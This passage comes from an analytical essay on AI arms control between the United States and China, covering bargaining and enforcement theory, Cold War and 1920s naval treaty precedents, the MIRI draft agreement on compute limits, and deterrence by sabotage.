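Washington and Beijing have accepted narrower rules about human decisions. In November 2024, Xi and Joe Biden agreed that AI should not control nuclear weapons. Two years later, according to Scott Bessent, Xi and Trump agreed that humans should take part in military decisions that use AI. Neither rule needs a metric, so an approval rule for AI research would be a more natural next step than a limit on compute or loss. But companies do most frontier AI research, whereas governments command their own armed forces, so each government would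 first have to know what the laboratories in its country were approving. China lets developers commission outside safety assessments but has not proposed independent monitors inside companies. In the United States, the September agreement between the White House and American companies is voluntary.

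## How does an uneven metric affect the chance of agreement?

An uneven metric lowers the chance of agreement, because the two governments would have to settle which gets the worse terms before signing. It would also make a treaty harder to keep, since the country with the worse terms has more reason to cheat. Governments have still signed arms treaties with different limits for each side, usually when each got something it wanted more than what it gave up.

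### Bargaining comes before enforcement

Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, argues that states have to agree on the terms of a treaty before they face the problem of cheating. There are usually several possible treaties that both sides would prefer to none, but the two sides rank them differently. For example, Washington and Beijing might both prefer some limit on AI research automation to an unrestricted race, but Washington might want to limit the task share while Beijing wanted to limit total compute.

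In Fearon's model, two states choose between two treaties. Each holds out in the hope that the other will give in, and both go without a treaty while they wait. A treaty produces a benefit of 1 a year, so if one state gets 0.7, the other gets 0.3. Let x be what a state gets from the treaty it prefers and y what it gets from the other one. If neither state gives in at once, then:

expected wait in years = (x − y) / [r × (1 + c₁ + c₂ − (x − y))]

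Here r is the yearly rate at which both states discount future benefits, and c₁ and c₂ are each state's yearly losses without a treaty.

Suppose r is 10% and each state loses 0.5 a year without a treaty. If the choice of metric decides who gets 0.7 and who gets 0.3, the expected wait is 2.5 years. If negotiators first remove half the bias, so that the shares are 0.6 and 0.4, the wait falls to 1.1 years. These values are invented. Agents' share of workdays at OpenAI rose from 76% to 85% in about three months of 2026, so a threshold that seemed sensible at the start of a 2.5-year dispute would probably be useless by the end.

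In the model, states that care more about the future also hold out longer, because the better treaty would benefit them for longer. A discount rate of 5% lengthens the wait from 2.5 years to five. An agreement that expires after a year or two should therefore be easier to reach than a permanent one. The formula may exaggerate the delay, however, because negotiators could adjust a metric in many ways, and Fearon warns that bargaining theory gives no clear prediction once states can offer compromises.

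The state that loses less from waiting tends to get its way. Fearon gives the example of John Foster Dulles, the US Secretary of State, who wrote in 1955 that the Soviet economy could not match American military output indefinitely. Dulles saw this as bargaining power that the United States should not give up for little in return. An American government that trusts its lead in chips could reason the same way today, but one that feared losing control of its own AI would see much more to lose by waiting.

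A lopsided treaty is also harder to enforce. Let v be what the treaty gives the worse-off state each year, a what that state would gain each year by cheating unnoticed, and c its yearly cost if the treaty collapses. In a treaty between equally powerful states, the worse-off one will comply only if:

r × time needed to detect cheating ≤ ln[(a + c) / (a − v)]

With a at 1.2 and c at 0.2, the right-hand side is 0.69 for an even treaty (v = 0.5) and 0.24 for a very uneven one (v = 0.1), so inspectors would have to detect cheating almost three times as fast under the uneven treaty. The task share is a risky basis for a treaty because it can be biased and would also be hard for inspectors to check.

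Fearon predicts that states will not bargain seriously when they expect that nobody could enforce a treaty. They may sign vague statements, or discuss how to make monitoring possible. The talks between the United States and China fit this prediction, since they have so far produced a dialogue but no numerical limits. The same outcome would also be expected if neither government wanted limits.

### A threshold at six months and at 24

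Suppose two countries advance at the same speed, with one 18 months ahead. If the leader reaches an agreed limit in six months, the follower reaches it in 24, so for 18 months the treaty stops only the leader. A metric biased strongly enough against the follower could reverse this order, so that the follower reaches the limit in six months and the leader in 24. The table shows the leader's advantage in months of normal progress.

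| Months from now | No treaty | Leader stops at month 6 | Follower stops at month 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 18 | 18 | 18 |
| 12 | 18 | 12 | 24 |
| 24 | 18 | 0 | 36 |

The leader loses its whole advantage in one case and doubles it in the other. Oscar Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* argues that dominance depends on the size of the gap in capabilities, because there is no single point at which reaching superintelligence a week early would make a country supreme. If China's AI is always nearly as good as America's, the United States is unlikely to be able to dominate China. A metric that binds one country two weeks early may therefore be tolerable, while one that binds it 18 months early changes the balance of power.

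Dan Wang estimates that the real American lead is six to nine months. A limit that tracked overall capability would bind only the United States for about that long. A limit on total compute could bind only the United States for much longer. If China doubled its compute every nine months, it would need about 25 months to reach today's American level.

The leader has another reason to refuse, besides losing its lead. The follower's promise to stop at the limit matters only in month 24, when the follower has caught up and has much less to fear from breaking it. Powell (2006) describes the general problem in *War as a Commitment Problem*. A temporarily strong state would accept a promise of future benefits in exchange for not using its strength now, but if power shifts far and fast enough, the other state is certain to want to break that promise later. The strong state foresees this and uses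 its power while it can. *Commitment Problems and Preventive War*, published by Political Violence at a Glance, notes that both states would prefer a reliable guarantee to a costly fight, but both know that any guarantee will be worthless once the rising state dominates.

Powell distinguishes such commitment problems from information problems, in which states hide their strength or misrepresent what they would accept. Better inspection helps with information problems, but it would not reassure a leader whose main worry is what the follower would do after catching up.

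The follower may hesitate to accept a treaty that at first binds only its rival if it expects to lead one day. Suppose it gains one unit for each month in which only its rival is bound and loses one for each month in which it alone is bound. If the treaty binds only its rival for the first 18 months, the follower gains 18 units. If it sees a 60% chance that it will later lead and be bound alone for 36 months, it expects to lose 21.6 units, which is more than it gains (ignoring any discount for the future). China has plenty of energy and could pool its laboratories, so its leaders may well expect to overtake the United States eventually. Their shortage of advanced chips makes this unlikely in the next two years, which is another reason why a short agreement would be easier to sign.

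### When different wishes help

Two countries that want different things can trade. In this example, the costs and values are in the same invented unit.

| Concession | Cost to the country that makes it | Value to the other country |
|---|---|---|
| The United States accepts a limit that binds it first | 5 | 8 |
| China lets inspectors into its laboratories | 4 | 7 |

Neither country would make its concession without getting one in return. If they exchange concessions, the United States gains 2 and China gains 4. A perfectly even metric might leave them with less to trade.

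The exchange can still fail if each government minds the other's gain. If Washington subtracted 60% of China's gain from its own, its result would be 2 − 0.6 × 4 = −0.4, and it would refuse. If both countries gained 3, each would get 1.2 by the same calculation and accept. Snidal (1991), in *Relative Gains and the Pattern of International Cooperation*, finds that concern about relative gains impedes cooperation between two rivals but matters much less when there are more. Frontier AI is close to the two-country case, so a difference that a group of ten countries might ignore could prevent a treaty between Washington and Beijing.

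Fearon thinks the fear of relative gains is the same as Powell's commitment problem, since a rival's gain is dangerous only if the rival can later turn it into military or economic pressure. He also thinks many governments that seem to worry about relative gains are just bargaining hard for a bigger share. A government that wants a bigger share may accept compensation, but one that fears domination will not give up its protection for payment.

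### What inspectors learn

*Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) explains another obstacle to agreement. In principle, a country can prove that it is obeying a treaty by letting inspectors look everywhere, but the inspectors would also see things that would help their own government in a conflict. A treaty therefore needs enough access to detect cheating, but not so much that the inspecting country would rather exploit what it has learned than keep the treaty. In some cases no level of access meets both conditions.

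The choice of metric affects how much access inspectors need. Suppose access is scored from 0 (none) to 100 (complete), and laboratories in one country can safely allow 50. If counting chips requires 30 and measuring the task share requires 80, only a treaty on chips is possible. If laboratories in the other country could safely allow only 20, even that treaty would fail.

Coe and Vaynman expect inspections to harm a closed state more than an open one, because outsiders learn more from a visit there. That suggests China would find the same inspections harder to accept. But American laboratories have their own reason to refuse. Records of how they automate research could help a follower catch up, and losing the lead could be more serious than the embarrassment China might face.

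Negotiators overcame a similar obstacle during the Cold War. In talks on medium-range missiles in the early 1980s, the United States demanded inspections at any time and in any place, then realised that it could not accept them itself. The resulting INF Treaty of 1987 relied on narrower inspections. At one production site, a sensor showed whether a missile leaving the factory was a banned type without revealing the technical details of permitted missiles. A comparable device for AI would have to show how far research was automated without revealing the research itself, which is much harder than recognising a missile.

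Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe place AI in a "dead zone" for arms control, in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025). They argue that military and civilian AI are so similar and so widely used that verifying limits would expose commercial and military secrets. They suggest that leading states and companies should at least agree on standards that keep military systems recognisable. Such standards would not help with research automation, because the same agents can improve a shopping assistant or a weapon.

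### The cruiser yardstick

In the 1920s, Britain and the United States argued for years about how to compare different kinds of warships. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 had allowed them equal total tonnages of battleships. It also limited each cruiser, a smaller and faster warship, to 10,000 tons and 8-inch guns, but it did not limit the number of cruisers.

The British and American navies wanted different kinds of cruisers. Britain had to protect long trade routes and had bases around the world where small ships could refuel, so it wanted many light cruisers with 6-inch guns. The United States had few bases in the Pacific, so it wanted fewer but larger cruisers that could travel far and carry 8-inch guns.

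In June 1927, delegates from Britain, the United States and Japan met in Geneva to limit cruisers. Britain and the United States both accepted equality in principle, but they disagreed about what should be equal. The Americans proposed a total of 250,000 to 300,000 tons for each of the two navies. The British said they needed 70 cruisers, which would have required a much higher total, and wanted to restrict the number of large ones. The Americans objected that a limit on 8-inch guns would favour Britain even more than it seemed to, because Britain could arm its many merchant ships with 6-inch guns in a war. The conference ended in August without a treaty, and in February 1929 the US Congress authorised 15 more heavy cruisers.

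Two months later, the American diplomat Hugh Gibson proposed a "yardstick", a formula that would convert different ships into equivalent tons according to their size, age and guns. If a ton of light cruiser counted as two-thirds of a ton of heavy cruiser, 15,000 tons of light cruisers would equal 10,000 tons of heavy cruisers. But the two governments never agreed on a general formula. Each navy had reason to rate the other's ships highly and its own modestly, just as the United States and China would each have reason to undervalue their own AI agents' work.

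Politics did more than the formula to advance the talks. Herbert Hoover became president in March 1929 and Ramsay MacDonald became prime minister in June. Both wanted a treaty, and MacDonald's government reduced Britain's requirement from 70 cruisers to 50. According to New Books Network, Vaynman's book *Enemies in Agreement* argues that the uncertainty created by political changes such as new leaders can make arms control possible. The changes of government in 1929 are at least consistent with this.

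The London Naval Treaty of April 1930 set separate limits for heavy and light cruisers.

| Cruisers, in tons | United States | Britain | Japan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guns above 6.1 inches | 180,000 | 146,800 | 108,400 |
| Guns of up to 6.1 inches | 143,500 | 192,200 | 100,450 |
| Total | 323,500 | 339,000 | 208,850 |

The Americans got more heavy cruisers and the British more light ones. The treaty also let the United States give up three of its 18 heavy cruisers and build 15,166 tons of light cruisers in place of each. Doing so would raise its cruiser total to 339,000 tons, the same as Britain's. The negotiators had thus agreed to exchange about 1.5 tons of light cruisers for each ton of heavy cruisers for three ships, although they could not agree on a rate for whole fleets.

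Japan's terms were worse. Its navy wanted 70% of the American tonnage in heavy cruisers and got 60%. To soften this, the United States agreed not to complete its last three heavy cruisers before 1936, 1937 and 1938 respectively. Until the first was ready, Japan could have 72% of the American tonnage. Many Japanese officers still resented the treaty, and Japan left the naval treaty system at the end of 1936. This fits Fearon's prediction that uneven treaties are harder to keep, but Japan's expansion in China and the growing power of its military were also important causes.

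### Unlike missiles, and unlike AI

American and Soviet negotiators faced a similar problem in the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT), which began in 1969. According to Fearon, the main obstacles were which missiles to count and how many each side could keep, while cheating was a smaller concern because satellites could detect missile silos. An interim agreement in 1972 left the Soviet Union with about 1,600 land-based missile launchers and the United States with 1,054. The United States could accept having fewer launchers partly because it led in bombers and in missiles with several warheads, neither of which the agreement limited.

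The unequal numbers were unpopular in the US Congress, which asked for equal levels in any future treaty. In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed on a common ceiling of 2,400 missile launchers and bombers. An American government that accepted a tighter AI limit than China's, even for good technical reasons, could expect similar objections.

Governments can also accept limits for different reasons. *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018) finds that the Nixon administration was pursuing disarmament, stability and advantage when it negotiated the 1972 treaty on missile defences. Beijing might therefore sign an AI treaty to slow the United States, while Washington might sign it to gain access to Chinese laboratories.

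The comparison between warships and AI fails for two reasons. Coe and Vaynman point out that warships took years to build in open shipyards, so spies and newspapers could detect serious cheating in time for a rival to respond. With AI, a company can take an afternoon to switch thousands of chips from serving customers to running research agents. A cruiser's guns also stayed the same size after the treaty, whereas a new model can make an hour of agent work worth twice as much. The two countries might therefore have to revise an exchange rate for AI every few months, and each revision would reopen the dispute.

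Delay may also matter more in AI research than it did in naval shipbuilding. A navy that built a ship a year late lost a year, but a laboratory that automates research a year late may fall further behind if the leader's AI speeds up its own improvement. The leader therefore has more to lose by stopping than a leading navy did, and the follower has more reason to fear a limit that stops only its own work.

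### Ways to even out the terms

The simplest remedy is to give the two countries different ceilings. If the United States has 70 units of research compute and China has 10, limits of 70 and 10 would bind both countries at the same time. But they would fix a ratio of seven to one, and China would probably object, as Japan's officers did in 1930. A compromise could hold the United States at 70 units and let China's ceiling rise by five units a year. After three years China could have 25 units, and the ratio would be 2.8 to one. A War on the Rocks article on future arms control questions the common assumption that agreements must preserve parity and symmetry.

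Different thresholds could also correct a known bias. In the earlier example of two laboratories with equally good AI, the one that did more engineering had a task share 17.5 points higher, so a treaty could set that laboratory's threshold 17.5 points higher. But the difference fell to 7.5 points when AI improved at choosing research directions, so the correction would soon be ten points too generous. The country hurt by the outdated correction would ask for a quick revision, and the other would want to keep it.

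A treaty could let each country choose between kinds of limit, as in the London treaty's swap. A country with many chips and few researchers might accept less AI labour in exchange for more compute for experiments. Negotiators would need to agree on only a few marginal exchange rates. Each country would probably take whichever option slows it least, so the treaty would restrain both a little less than one would expect from its numbers.

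Another remedy is to introduce the limit in stages. In the example with six and 24 months, the leader could slow to half speed at month six instead of stopping, and both countries could stop at month 24. The leader would then keep a nine-month advantage instead of losing all 18. This is better for the leader but allows nine more months of progress at the frontier, so it makes sense only if the original limit was well below the dangerous level. A softer first stage could require only a report or an inspection, which would burden the leader little even if the metric is biased.

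The United States could also offer China more chips. Suppose China's compute doubles every eight months and must double three times to reach a compute threshold, which would take until month 24. If American exports doubled China's compute on the first day, it would reach the threshold in month 16, and the United States would be bound alone for ten months instead of 18. In return, China could accept inspections that it might otherwise refuse.

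Giving China chips makes Powell's problem worse, because they make China stronger and Washington can't take them back if China breaks the treaty. Karl Mueller of RAND writes in the volume by Kreps and colleagues that rewards work best when they are ongoing and depend on good behaviour. Washington could send chips in small batches after each successful inspection, or rent China computing power in monitored data centres. China would then have to trust the United States not to cut off the supply, and American export controls have given it little reason to do so.

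### The MIRI draft agreement

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues instead propose identical limits for everyone, set so low that both leading countries have already passed them. Their draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants to halt the development of superintelligence.

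| Size of training run, in calculations | Rule |
|---|---|
| Above 10²⁴ | Banned |
| Between 10²² and 10²⁴ | Allowed with approval and monitoring |
| Below 10²² | Unrestricted |

DeepSeek's R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ calculations to train and OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120B about 5 × 10²⁴, so the limit would prevent both companies from repeating those runs. It would restrict both countries from the first day, not only the leader. The compute needed for a given ability has been falling about threefold a year, so a fixed limit on calculations alone would allow more and more capable models. The draft therefore also restricts research on better training methods.

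Identical rules would still have unequal effects. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the agreement would give up the American lead in AI. Both countries could go on using existing models, so American companies would keep some advantage at first, but they could not develop better models to maintain it. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If they are right, the American lead is fairly small, and the mutual halt would gain far more time than those six months.

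The draft gives the two countries equal political standing. They would be the first members of the executive council governing the agreement, and each could gather its own evidence of the other's compliance, so neither would have to trust an international inspectorate. Owners of more than 16 H100-equivalents, worth about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep them in monitored facilities. The United States would have far more chips to place under monitoring, but China would have to reveal its smuggled ones. Because each country would assume that the other was hiding chips, Scher and colleagues would also have intelligence agencies and police search for them rather than rely on voluntary declarations.

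Export controls would mainly target countries outside the agreement, so China could presumably buy chips more easily if it joined. That could be a substantial reward for joining, though China could use the chips only under supervision.

Research automation is the draft's weak point. The draft is meant to stop AI development before AI can automate much of the research. Scher and colleagues say that once such systems exist, governments would also have to control how people run them, which requires more invasive measures. Agents already supplied most of the workdays in OpenAI's research organisation by late 2026. A ban on large training runs would leave those agents in place, and the United States has the most chips to run them on. The ban on research would have to stop them from finding better methods, and inspectors would need to look inside laboratories to enforce it.

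Scher and colleagues accept that neither government is willing to sign this agreement yet. They propose starting with transparency and confidence-building and adding restrictions later. That would give each country time to learn how the rules affected it, but neither would have a guarantee in the early stages that the other would ever accept the later ones.

### Does deterrence avoid the problem?

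One attraction of MAIM, the doctrine of deterrence by sabotage, is that a government can draw its own red line without its rival agreeing on a metric. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) argues that red lines also do not have to be precise. American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response. They have not said exactly how destructive, and no rival has tested the threshold. Laws also often rely on imprecise words such as "reasonable" and still influence what people do.

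Hendrycks and Khoja accept that a line can be too vague. A rival would learn almost nothing from a threat to attack when it reaches "AGI". They think the case is clear enough when a huge fleet of AIs develops the next generation of AI with full autonomy. For less obvious cases, they recommend that governments keep talking. If talks fail, a government can use a small act of sabotage to warn its rival that it has gone too far, before anyone does something worse.

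If they are right, a biased metric matters less. A government could look at all the evidence and would not have to attack just because one number had passed 80%. It could allow for its rival's chip prices or habit of copying.

Five months before Hendrycks and Khoja's essay, MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) argued that deterrence works only if the deterring state can detect a violation and has clearly communicated what counts as one. AI's contribution to research grows gradually, so a laboratory can take many small steps, none of which seems to justify an attack. MIRI also considers the plan circular, because states are supposed to use the threat of sabotage to obtain inspections, but without inspections they may not know when to carry out the threat. Uncertainty might make leaders cautious or lead them to assume the worst and act early.

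Delaney also doubts that there are clear lines but notes two replies. Russia does not know exactly which incursion would lead a NATO country to shoot down its aircraft, yet the risk probably restrains it. China would also probably start with cyberattacks or minor sabotage, which would give the United States time to understand the message. Delaney gives a 70% chance that China would expect American superintelligence to leave it nearly powerless, a 60% chance that it would then delay American AI by at least six months through sabotage, and a 60% chance that the United States would then back down. Multiplying these gives about a 25% chance that deterrence works as its supporters describe.

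These critics do not discuss national bias in detail, but it strengthens both of their objections. A government that thinks a red line is unfair may ignore it as an attempt to hold its country back. It may also misread the line, because it judges its own progress by a different metric. The two invented countries in the previous section show how this could happen, even while AI is only an ordinary tool in both. If Country B drew its red line at AI labour worth 10,000 researchers, Country A would be over it with 12,000. If A drew its red line at a task share of 80%, B would be over it with 82%. Each government would think that the other had crossed a line and that it had done nothing wrong itself.

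The target might then misread the first act of sabotage. A government that knew it had crossed a line could take minor sabotage as a warning, but one that believed it had respected every reasonable limit would be more likely to see it as an unprovoked attack and retaliate.

MIRI proposes setting the limit earlier, at the production of advanced chips or at large concentrations of compute, which a rival can observe more easily. This would reduce the uncertainty but not the bias. A common limit on compute would be the easiest to observe, but also one of the most uneven, because it would bind the United States long before China.

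Sabotage would also harm the two countries unequally. If each destroyed the other's largest AI data centre, the United States would lose about 14 times as much compute as China would lose at a site like Horinger. The United States has only about seven times as much compute in total, so it would lose a larger share as well. Mueller notes that a state that is losing the race might gladly accept a smaller loss to inflict a larger one on its opponent. China might therefore be harder to deter than the United States, even if both considered the red line fair.

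Hendrycks and Khoja want governments to use multilateral talks to clarify and revise their red lines, and they think the more stable forms of deterrence would include verification. In those talks, governments would have to agree on what to measure and how much inspectors may see. Deterrence can start without an agreed metric, but the two governments would still have to negotiate one to make it stable.
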